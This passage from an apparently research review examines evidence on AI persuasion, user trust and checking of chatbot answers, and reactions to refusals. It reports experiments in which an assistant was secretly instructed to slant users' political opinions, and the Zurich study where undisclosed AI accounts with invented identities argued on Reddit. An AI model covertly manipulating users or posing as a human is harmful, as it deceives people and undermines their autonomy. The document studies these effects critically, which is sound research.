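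| Secretly favoured social media while participants did a paid task on that subject | The voters, during the first four weeks | 0.17 |
| Secretly argued about basic income when the subject fitted | The voters whom the argument reached | 0.068 |
| Secretly argued about basic income when the subject fitted | All the voters assigned to it | 0.034 |

The survey panel's results show that the models could persuade people. The social media test is the most informative because the slant was hidden but the subject was set. It produced a clear effect, even though the comparison group heard a balanced account that included the benefits. The topics differ, so the drop from 0.36 to 0.17 does not measure how much hiding the slant reduces persuasion. But hiding the slant evidently doesn't prevent persuasion by itself. The effect became very small only when the conversation was no longer about the issue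 being argued.

An argument made in passing is short. When the assistant raised basic income in passing, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chats. Such an argument also competes for attention with whatever the person came for. Someone who has asked how to pay off a credit card can read or skip a sentence about basic income and return to the credit card, while people in the open chats had nothing else to respond to. The experiment did not measure attention, so this part of the explanation is plausible but untested.

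Some of the effect had probably also faded. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, when some of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the slant ended. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey of how long the effects on views of basic income lasted, because the first had found so little. If the effect of the open conversation had faded as effects did in the British experiments, about 0.14 SD would have been left after a month, still twice the complier effect. Fading therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

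Another hint of fading comes from people who had a conversation with an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. Their complier effect was 0.14 SD. But people were not randomly assigned to this group, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only about one in nine openings, so many of them would not have seen an argument that day.

If the message was too weak, more of it might help. To test this, the researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A second passing remark may add little to the first, or people who often talk about money and policy may have firmer views on them.

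This result is weaker than it looks, however, because both amounts are tiny for eight weeks of use. If the effect had risen in proportion to the number of conversations, it would have been roughly 0.02 SD in the lowest third and 0.05 SD in the highest, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that 20 such conversations would be as harmless as two.

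### What a determined company could do

Persuasion was easier in this experiment than it would normally be because people are easily swayed on the issue tested, the researchers paid for regular use, and they added prompts that steered users towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more familiar and divisive issue.

Other features of the study held the effect down. Participants knew that they were in a study, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. They had used the assistant for only a month beforehand. The hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, and the models had no special training in persuasion. Such training might not have added much. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3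 points to the effect of open-source models but only about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. The ordinary training that developers give their models made a bigger difference, with a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o. Increasing an effect of 0.034 SD by the same proportion, about 40%, would still leave it below 0.05. A company that wanted a much larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue for longer.

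Users might then notice, since they noticed even the restrained version. People with the slanted assistant agreed more than the control group that it was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are small, but three to four times as large as the effect on opinions about basic income. Neither trust in the assistant nor the number of messages people sent fell detectably. The payments would have kept many participants using it regardless, so we can't estimate from this study how many paying customers would leave.

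### When people want the conversation

Vaccine chatbots offer a useful contrast because their purpose is open and their users may have questions about vaccines. Two randomised trials tested chatbots on parents whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The trials had opposite results, and the more positive result came from the field.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that was closer to a laboratory study. It recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada through paid online panels. Some talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o for at least three minutes, some read official health leaflets for at least as long, and some received nothing. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot raised parents' stated likelihood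 of vaccinating by 0.48 SD in its usual style and 0.33 SD in a chattier one, while the leaflets raised it by 0.53 SD. After 45 days, the leaflets still had a small effect, but neither version of the chatbot had a detectable one. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received nothing.

The chatbot groups also lost more participants. Of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot, 72 started that part of the survey but left before answering the main question, compared with nine of the 325 assigned to the leaflets. These participants were paid, and people who come across a chatbot on a clinic's website may be quicker to leave. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents who seek out a chatbot may be more motivated to keep talking.

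Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied parents from 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province. Parents in half the classes, chosen at random, could use a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat whenever they liked for two weeks. 81% of these parents used it, typically once and for about three minutes. By the end, 7.1% had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the parents without the chatbot. Nearly half had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

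Most of the 7.1% were bookings, which parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group. Coordinators also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and these reminders could have prompted some bookings even from parents who never opened the link. Dividing the effect by the 81% who used the chatbot would therefore not give a valid complier effect.

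The Chinese chatbot increased bookings without detectably changing parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. The likely explanation is that it mostly helped willing parents to act. About three-quarters of them were already willing, and the chatbot could tell them where to go and how to book. Parents in the online trial put their likelihood of vaccinating at only 27 out of 100 on average, so that chatbot was trying to persuade reluctant people. The petition experiments support this explanation because they found the same division between changing minds and prompting action, although the two vaccine trials also differed in country, chatbot and length of access. An online study that measured only attitudes would have missed the increase in bookings.

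People can also ask for counterarguments without knowing who will answer. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion, ask others to challenge it, and award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their view. Over several months ending in early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there without telling the users. Some of the accounts had invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of comments by people.

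None of the users had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Velez and colleagues also had to hide their chatbot's instructions, but they obtained consent by warning participants that persuasion was possible. That warning may have made participants more resistant, a problem the Zurich team avoided by experimenting on users without their consent.

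The Reddit result is the most striking field evidence for AI persuasion, but it is hard to interpret. People go to that forum to hear the other side, and they give up nothing by awarding a delta. Whether a human or an AI wrote a given comment was not randomized, and the human average includes many low-effort comments. The false identities may also have made the AI's comments more persuasive. Still, the result suggests that strong effects can occur outside a paid survey when a person has asked for an argument and stays to read it.

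### How worried to be

The size of the laboratory effects alarms some researchers. Vargiu and Nai argue that if conversation with AI moves opinions more than most campaign tools can, the important question is who controls it. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of a widely used model could quickly run a mass persuasion campaign. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, quoted in Science News, is most concerned about persuasive falsehoods, which she calls "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

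Sceptics reply that hardly anyone has these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people might not sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, only about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the experiment ran in the final months before the vote. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week that September. The people who do raise politics probably follow it closely and are hard to persuade.

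A small share of conversations can still involve a larger share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has a hundred over a ten-week campaign. If 0.5% of conversations concern elections, that averages one election conversation for every two such users, although in practice a minority of users will account for most of them. In the field, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of one percentage point, and their result is compatible with anything from a slight backfire to nearly four points. They note that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

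The evidence so far supports the sceptics about the case people seem to fear most, in which an everyday assistant slips political remarks into unrelated conversations. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion researcher quoted by Science News, imagines a chatbot that answers a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The eight-week experiment tested a more relevant version of that remark and found very little effect. The laboratory figures are a better guide to the effect of a chatbot that people open to discuss an issue, if the forecast also accounts for how many people will open it and how the effect fades afterwards.

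No one appears to have tested what happens when voters, unprompted, ask a familiar assistant about a ballot measure and get a slanted answer. These voters would be paying attention to the relevant subject, and the slant would be hidden from them. The social media test is the closest match, and its 0.17 SD is probably a better first estimate of the effect on them than either 0.034 or 0.36.

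## Trust: what people say, and what they check

A slanted or mistaken answer does less harm if the person checks it against another source. Researchers usually treat such checking as a question of trust. But "trust" covers both how people feel about a chatbot and what they do with its answers, and evidence about one can be a poor guide to the other.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

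*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. It treats trust as an attitude, which people report, and reliance as behaviour, which researchers can observe. A person may distrust a system and still rely on it because nothing else is available.

Suppose the woman with the headache thinks she is just tired, and a chatbot suggests migraine. A researcher could ask her to rate her trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7, which is quick but doesn't show what she would do. The researcher could instead ask what she thinks is causing the headache, show her the chatbot's answer, and record whether she switches. Most of the 22 experiments collected answers in stages like this. Without her first answer, the researcher couldn't tell whether the chatbot had influenced her or she already suspected migraine. A researcher could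 also record whether she opens another source before deciding, but this requires tracking software or a company's logs.

Switching to the chatbot's answer is only desirable when the chatbot is right. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. A study can detect both only if it includes right and wrong advice. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, someone who copies every answer will score 90%, and researchers can't tell from the score that she never noticed the error.

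Records of checking are incomplete too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that people can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the mistake. In the studies it reviewed, researchers nearly always measured reliance but seldom measured the doubt or checking that might have preceded it.

### When people cannot check, and when they can

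*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy between participants, from 53% to 100% correct.

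Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. But on questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, seeing one lowered accuracy from 38% to about 20%. On the easy questions in that set, accuracy fell by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also underused good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

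The same people therefore relied too much on wrong suggestions and too little on right ones, probably because they could not tell which were which. A more accurate chatbot improved their results, but the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement with good and bad chatbots did not differ significantly.

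The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so the experiment cannot show how many errors caseworkers would have caught at work. They were also given a clear suggestion without having to ask. When Gosciak and colleagues put a sample of the questions to a real chatbot built for Los Angeles caseworkers, it answered 85% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice and 76% when they were open-ended. The researchers acknowledge that the benefits may be smaller in real use. The harm from wrong answers is harder to predict, because caseworkers at their desks can look up a rule but may not have time.

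*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did let people check a chatbot's answers. In the study, 199 Prolific participants answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could visit any website, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

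Most participants checked on either every question or none. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page on each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether they checked. People who reported more trust in chatbots checked less, did better when the chatbot was right and did worse when it was wrong, and these two differences cancelled out overall. However, the researchers asked about trust at the end, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had caught a mistake.

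Opening ordinary websites was not associated with better answers, although consulting another AI was. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results conflict, so searching might help more with ordinary questions. Still, we can't assume that people found an error just because logs show they checked.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high as with the neutral version. The tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers, so a company looking only at browsing records would have missed the problem.

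Two features of this study probably made checking look more common than it is in everyday use. Every question came with a web-search button and a small reward for accuracy. The researchers also excluded anyone who had copied the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, judging that they had made no real effort. Excluding such participants is a normal way to clean survey data, but a released product will have users who behave the same way.

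Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found that people rarely checked references even when asked to judge accuracy. Twelve undergraduates assessed answers from nine AI systems, with no instructions about the references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every system. They were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. These rates measure how often the students used the references, not how many students used them. Twelve people are too few to estimate how users in general behave, but the result suggests that neither visible references nor a request to assess accuracy is enough to make people open sources.

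### People who check, and answers that go unchecked

The main field evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages.

People's own accounts are very different. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified chatbots' answers some but not all of the time, 1.4% said they always did, and 3.9% said they never did. The survey took place in May 2025, two months after the browsing that Pew analysed.

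The survey counts people and Pew counts visits, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that about 94% of people claim to check but don't. Someone who checks one answer in a hundred belongs to the 94.7% and also accounts for 99 visits without a click.

Pew's click rate of 1% per visit doesn't measure how many people opened a source. About 520 of the 900 adults saw at least one AI summary, averaging roughly 24 each, and 1% of the 12,593 visits is about 126 clicks. The rate would be the same whether 126 different people made those clicks, in which case about a quarter of the people who saw a summary opened a source that month, or a few people made them all.

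The two figures also cover different behaviour. The survey asked about chatbots and counted any kind of checking, including asking a friend. Pew counted clicks on links in Google's summaries, and could match only the first three sources cited in each. In 8% of visits to pages with a summary, people clicked an ordinary search result instead. Some of them may have been checking the summary, and other people may have checked it by searching again. In the browser-extension study, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened, even though many participants checked every answer. Counting clicks on cited sources can therefore miss most of the checking that people do.

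| Finding | What the percentage counts | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 94.7% report checking some but not all of the time (Warren and colleagues) | People | Survey of people who use AI at least monthly |
| 41% opened a non-AI page on every question (Yazan and colleagues) | People | Paid quiz with a search button |
| 12% click rate on ChatGPT's references (Ouyang and Narechania) | Use of references | Students asked to judge accuracy |
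| 1% clicked a source cited in the summary (Pew) | Visits to pages with a summary | Ordinary Google searches |

Together, the figures suggest that most people check sometimes, but that very few AI answers lead anyone to open the cited source. The rate per answer is more relevant to a company deciding whether users will catch a particular error, and the 94.7% gives almost no assurance that they will. But the 1% is an average over all kinds of searches, including many that nobody needs to verify, so it doesn't show that only 1% of users would check a drug dose. In the survey, 38.9% of people said that important or high-stakes subjects led them to double-check.

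In Pew's records, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, but this doesn't show that summaries stop people from clicking. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word and only 8% of searches of one or two words. People searching for a website's name want a link, whereas many who type a question just want an answer and might click less often even without a summary.

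*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (August 2026) reports the same percentages and acknowledges that they cannot establish cause. It appears to analyse the same records, so it does not show whether habits have changed since the spring of 2025. Google's summaries and the public's experience with them have had time to change since then.

Random assignment would solve the problem of different searches. The Washington Post used it in late 2024, before launching an AI search feature. Of 37,561 readers who searched its website, 10,922 saw the usual results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles, and the rest saw only the results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) uses the experiment to study how AI search affects which news people read. A company could use the same design to test which way of displaying sources leads more people to open them.

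### Trust after the first conversation

All the experiments so far lasted a single session. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind paid 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations; for another, a profile based on a long questionnaire; and for a third, no personal information.

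As the days passed, people in all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful, by about 0.14 points per session on each rating. Personalisation did not speed up either increase. People's reported willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose by 0.08 points per session. They also reported feeling closer to it, although that alone is not evidence of emotional dependence.

A one-day study would have given a misleading picture of personalisation. After the first session, people using either personalised chatbot were less willing to take advice than people using the ordinary one, but by the fifth session the gap had narrowed considerably. The memory-based chatbot had no past conversations to draw on during the first day, so they cannot have caused its initial disadvantage. The researchers suggest that its instructions for personalising may have been responsible.

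These ratings show that trust grew, not whether people became too reliant on the chatbot. To test this through behaviour, the researchers asked participants to judge a chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Personalisation did not detectably increase the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. The researchers ran the test only once, after the final session, so it cannot show whether five days of use made anyone less careful.

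Ordinary use may not produce the same steady rise. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway who used Snapchat's My AI as they liked for four weeks in 2024. Some found it more natural to use over time, but others became more critical as they noticed inaccuracies or advertising, and several planned to stop using it. One participant happily followed its carbonara recipe, while another would use the chatbot only for inspiration because its claims were impossible to verify. A single trust score would not show that people accept a chatbot's help with some tasks and not others.

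The participants came from the researchers' own networks and answered only open-ended questions, so the study can't show how common either reaction is. It also didn't record whether they checked answers. But it suggests one reason trust might appear to rise in deployment. If dissatisfied users leave, the average trust of those who remain will go up even if nobody changes their mind. The five-day study limited this problem by paying people to return, although it too reported only on those who finished. A company that wants to know whether its users are becoming more trusting has to follow the same people over time, including those who quit.

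Reliance over time will matter even more for AI agents that ask permission before they act. A log of approvals would show how often users said yes, but not whether they had read each proposal. Recording whether they opened the proposed change, and how long they spent on it, would be more informative. Researchers would still need to compare how users respond to good and bad proposals, because approving a good one unread does no immediate harm and looks the same in the approval log as careful agreement.

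### Warnings, confidence labels and explanations

Warren and colleagues tested several ways of showing people when to check a chatbot's answer, in a study of 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots also included a confidence label, a percentage or icons representing sources.

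Participants were poor at spotting errors without help. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. The incorrect answers included advice to start a blood-pressure drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Labelling an answer as high-confidence rather than low-confidence raised its accuracy rating by 0.15 points, as much as being correct did. An unreliable confidence label could therefore mislead people about as much as an answer's real quality informs them.

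The effect of the indicators on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. People outside a study often never find out, so the small effect beforehand is probably more relevant. Even that effect may be smaller in a live product, since participants had to study a single screenshot for at least 30 seconds. The earlier comparison of written scenarios with working chatbots showed that small design features can lose their effect in live conversation. Participants also only gave ratings and didn't have to act on an answer.

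General warnings look weak even in controlled studies. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific warnings seem more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them find its errors. The difference makes sense, because a notice attached to every answer gives people no reason to check one answer over another.

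Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In experiments, by contrast, cited sources were associated with less reliance on incorrect answers. If people have to open the source to find the error, they will probably seldom get that benefit in real use, given Pew's 1%. Sources might even increase trust in a wrong answer if people find them reassuring but don't open them. Excerpts shown beside the claim could avoid this problem, since they would take less effort to use and some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them.

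None of the 18 studies in the main table of Blanchard and colleagues' review tested a warning, an explanation or a source display on the ordinary users of a released product. The only one they label a field experiment tested training in prompt writing for management consultants. They describe studies of real settings as rare. The controlled results can help a company choose which fixes to try, but they don't show how much a fix would change checking or reliance after release. In the controlled studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, interventions improved people's ability to rely on the right advice in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

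### Telling people that it is a bot

The field evidence is better on disclosure, where a company tells customers they are talking to a chatbot. Disclosure reduced purchases in a field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019). *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers bought less because they saw a disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Several online experiments also find that telling customers they are dealing with a chatbot lowers their opinion of the service. But in a scenario study by Mozafari and colleagues, this disclosure made people less likely to stay with a company when the service was very important to them, and more likely to stay when the chatbot had failed. People may expect less of a bot and so forgive its failures more easily.

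The field and online results agree, which is encouraging, but all these studies are from 2023 or earlier. Customers' experience of chatbots was very different in 2019. Many people now probably assume that a chat window on a company's website is a bot, so they would learn nothing new from disclosure. The sales lost in 2019 are therefore a poor basis for predicting how disclosure would affect sales today.

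Gnewuch and colleagues ran both a field experiment and an online one, which is rare, although they tested a different kind of disclosure. A telecommunications company's customer-service chat always introduced itself as an automated chatbot, but employees secretly answered the messages it couldn't handle. Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly varied what 8,966 customers learned about these employees. Some customers saw them mentioned in the opening message, and some saw a notice when an employee was taking over.

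Customers who knew about the employees wrote longer and more natural sentences. The software interpreted these less accurately, so more messages went to employees. The online experiment reproduced these results and helped to explain them. People wanted to make a good impression once they knew a human might be reading.

A finding about people can apply to a new product even if its practical effect changes. Customers might well respond the same way today, but employees probably wouldn't have the extra work, because current language models have little trouble with full sentences.

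Repeating the 2019 sales experiment would now be difficult in the EU, where the AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A company there could still randomise the wording of the disclosure and measure whether customers buy, leave or check what the chatbot tells them.

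## Whether people accept a refusal

A refusal gives people no answer to check, but they still have to decide what to do next. Suppose the woman with the headache asks whether she can take a double dose of her painkillers, and the chatbot declines to answer. Researchers could judge whether she accepts the refusal by how she rates it, whether she stays in the conversation, or whether she repeats the question.

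These measures can disagree. She might hate the reply but ring a pharmacist instead. She might stay only to put the question another way. Or she might close the chat and ask a different chatbot, which would look the same in the first company's log as giving up. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of 22 creative writers, used a more demanding definition of acceptance: being willing to reflect on one's use of AI after a refusal, instead of wanting to ignore or bypass it. It found that acceptance in this sense is a matter of degree. The main large studies record either ratings or behaviour, but not both for the same person. (In *What AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) the roles are the other way round, and scripted users turn down a chatbot's referral to crisis help.)

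### How people rate refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 American participants from Prolific rate 3,840 replies, eight each. Every request looked harmless by itself, such as asking for some classic jokes, and came with a motive for the participant to adopt. One participant might be a humorist compiling a book, and another might want jokes to turn against a particular group. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and they were of five types. For the painkiller question, these would look roughly like this:

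| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Refusal with an explanation | "I can't advise on that, because too high a dose could harm you." |
| Redirection | "I can't advise on doses, but I can suggest other ways to ease a headache." |
| Partial compliance | "Safe doses vary with the drug and the person, and the packet leaflet gives the limits." |
| Full compliance | The maximum dose of the drug she named, and whether a double dose would exceed it |

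Participants rated all four types of refusal below full compliance. Partial compliance did best of these, lowering ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The participant's motive made almost no difference overall. People preferred a full answer even when they were pretending to want it for something harmful, and they reacted somewhat worse to refusals than people with an innocent motive did.

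Partial compliance may work less well in real use than it did in the study. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't say that the chatbot is refusing. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice the refusal. Participants also had no use for the answer, so its vagueness caused them no trouble. The woman with the headache would soon realise that she still didn't know how many tablets to take, and might well ask again. Participants saw only one reply to each request, so the study could not measure these later reactions.

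The finding about motive is also weak evidence about real users, since the researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in character. Someone who is only pretending to have a motive has less reason to mind when a chatbot misjudges it. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who use chatbots for mental health support described feeling insulted or watched when a chatbot mistook an innocent purpose for a risky one, which suggests that real motives matter more. One had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot advised them to see a doctor.

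How often a chatbot refuses also matters. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 factual questions with an AI's replies, many of which were deliberately wrong. Depending on the group, the AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions. When it declined two, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it declined four, the same reasons raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance.

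Even 1.91 is a poor score. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A low rating for refusals is therefore not enough reason for a company to make its system refuse less often. The refusals also did not detectably change how people rated the system as a whole at the end. A company that surveys its users once a month might therefore not notice a problem with refusals, even if asking for a rating after every reply could lead it to conclude that the problem is serious.

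These refusals were admissions of ignorance, and people seem to react differently to safety refusals. The evidence comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On this public website, people type a request of their own, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

| Type of reply | Share of comparisons won |
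|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% |
| Answer that mentions an ethical concern | 38% |
| Refusal because of a technical limit, such as no access to live data | 16% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Voters did not seem to mind an ethical remark if the model still did the task. They were more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

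Unlike the participants in the two experiments, Arena voters had chosen their own requests. But they saw each refusal beside another model's reply, which often did what they asked, whereas someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal. Pasch also left out conversations with more than one message from the user, about 14% of the total, so the data exclude anyone who tried again after a refusal. The votes also can't show whether people would have left.

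### Finding an experiment in the logs

A field experiment that randomly assigns refusals could test whether they drive people away, but the company would have to deliberately answer some risky requests. A business that rents its model from a provider usually can't adjust the refusals. Comparing users who received a refusal with users who received an answer would be misleading because the two groups asked for different things.

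Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, got around this with a natural experiment, in which chance assigns people to conditions without anyone having planned it. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants it. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. If only chance decided which requests the model refused, any consistent difference in what users did next must come from the refusal.

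The method has four steps.

1. Keep the English conversations whose opening message scores above 0.01 on an OpenAI tool that rates how risky a text is. Harmless messages score close to zero, and models seldom refuse them.
2. Have a language model label the first reply as a refusal or an answer, and record whether the user then sent another message.
3. Convert each opening message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The risk score is added as one more number.
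4. Pair each refused message with a nearly identical one that the same model answered, and compare how often the users continued.

Matching of this kind is easy to understand but wastes data. Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, refused 537 risky messages, but only 61 pairs were close enough to use. Kireyev's main estimate therefore uses every conversation, with the help of two predictions made from the opening message. One, *m*, is the chance that the user would continue if the model answered. The other, *e*, is the chance that the model would refuse. If *Y* is 1 for a user who continued and 0 for one who did not, and *N* is the number of refused conversations, then:

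Effect = (1/*N*) × [ Σ over refused (*Y* − *m*) − Σ over answered *w* × (*Y* − *m*) ], where *w* = *e* / (1 − *e*)

The sum over refused conversations measures how far users fell short of what they were predicted to do if they had received an answer. That prediction may be wrong, so the sum over answered conversations measures its error, giving more weight to messages that the model was likely to refuse. Subtracting this error corrects the estimate.

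In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the user's predicted chance of continuing if given an answer was 0.293. The user left, so the conversation contributes −0.293. The user who got the episode had a predicted chance of 0.371 and also left. With *e* at 0.497, the weight is 0.99, so this conversation contributes +0.37. Comparing the two conversations directly would have shown no effect, because both users left. Adding the contributions of all 36,410 conversations in this group and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives a loss of 13.4 percentage points in the chance of continuing.

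Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because, in a large enough sample, it is correct if either *m* or *e* is correct. This helps here because the predicted chance of refusing the *Encanto* request was about one half, while the model had refused it nine times out of ten.

### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is that, among messages with the same content and risk score, nothing else affects both the model's decision to refuse and the user's decision to continue. A feature of a message that the embedding misses could violate it. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 groups with precise estimates, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, while in the other seven a weaker one could do so.

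The model must also have had some chance of answering. Llama 2 refused 68% of risky messages, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. Refusals can therefore be hardest to measure in the strictest models, where a company might most want to study them.

Another assumption, that one conversation doesn't affect another, is doubtful. In the group with the *Encanto* request, 93% of conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. One user sent the same yes-or-no question twice in a month, left when the model refused, and carried on when it answered. If the refusal came first and prompted the other attempt, the user was recorded as leaving but actually retried. Kireyev widened the margins of error to allow for repeat users, but that doesn't correct this problem.

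The estimate also averages over the refusals that a model happened to give, without separating them by wording.

### What refusals cost

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Because some models appear more than once, there were 19 groups, and 13 of them gave precise enough estimates. In seven of those 13, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The table shows those seven and three of the other six.

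| Model and sample | Effect of a refusal on continuing (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, sample enriched with risky messages | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
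| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, enriched sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, enriched sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Koala's users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but after adjustment, the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points and could be zero. Most of the raw gap arose because people who send the kind of message that Koala refused tend to leave early anyway.

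Both GPT-4o results come from the same model version and website, over roughly the same months. Kireyev concludes that the negative effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model. That is plausible, but the gap between 7.6 and 2.9 is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the difference falls just short of statistical significance if the two samples are independent. The messages behind the smaller figure had a lower median risk score, 0.14 in the enriched sample compared with 0.18 in general traffic, after excluding messages at or below the 0.01 cutoff, as both estimates do.

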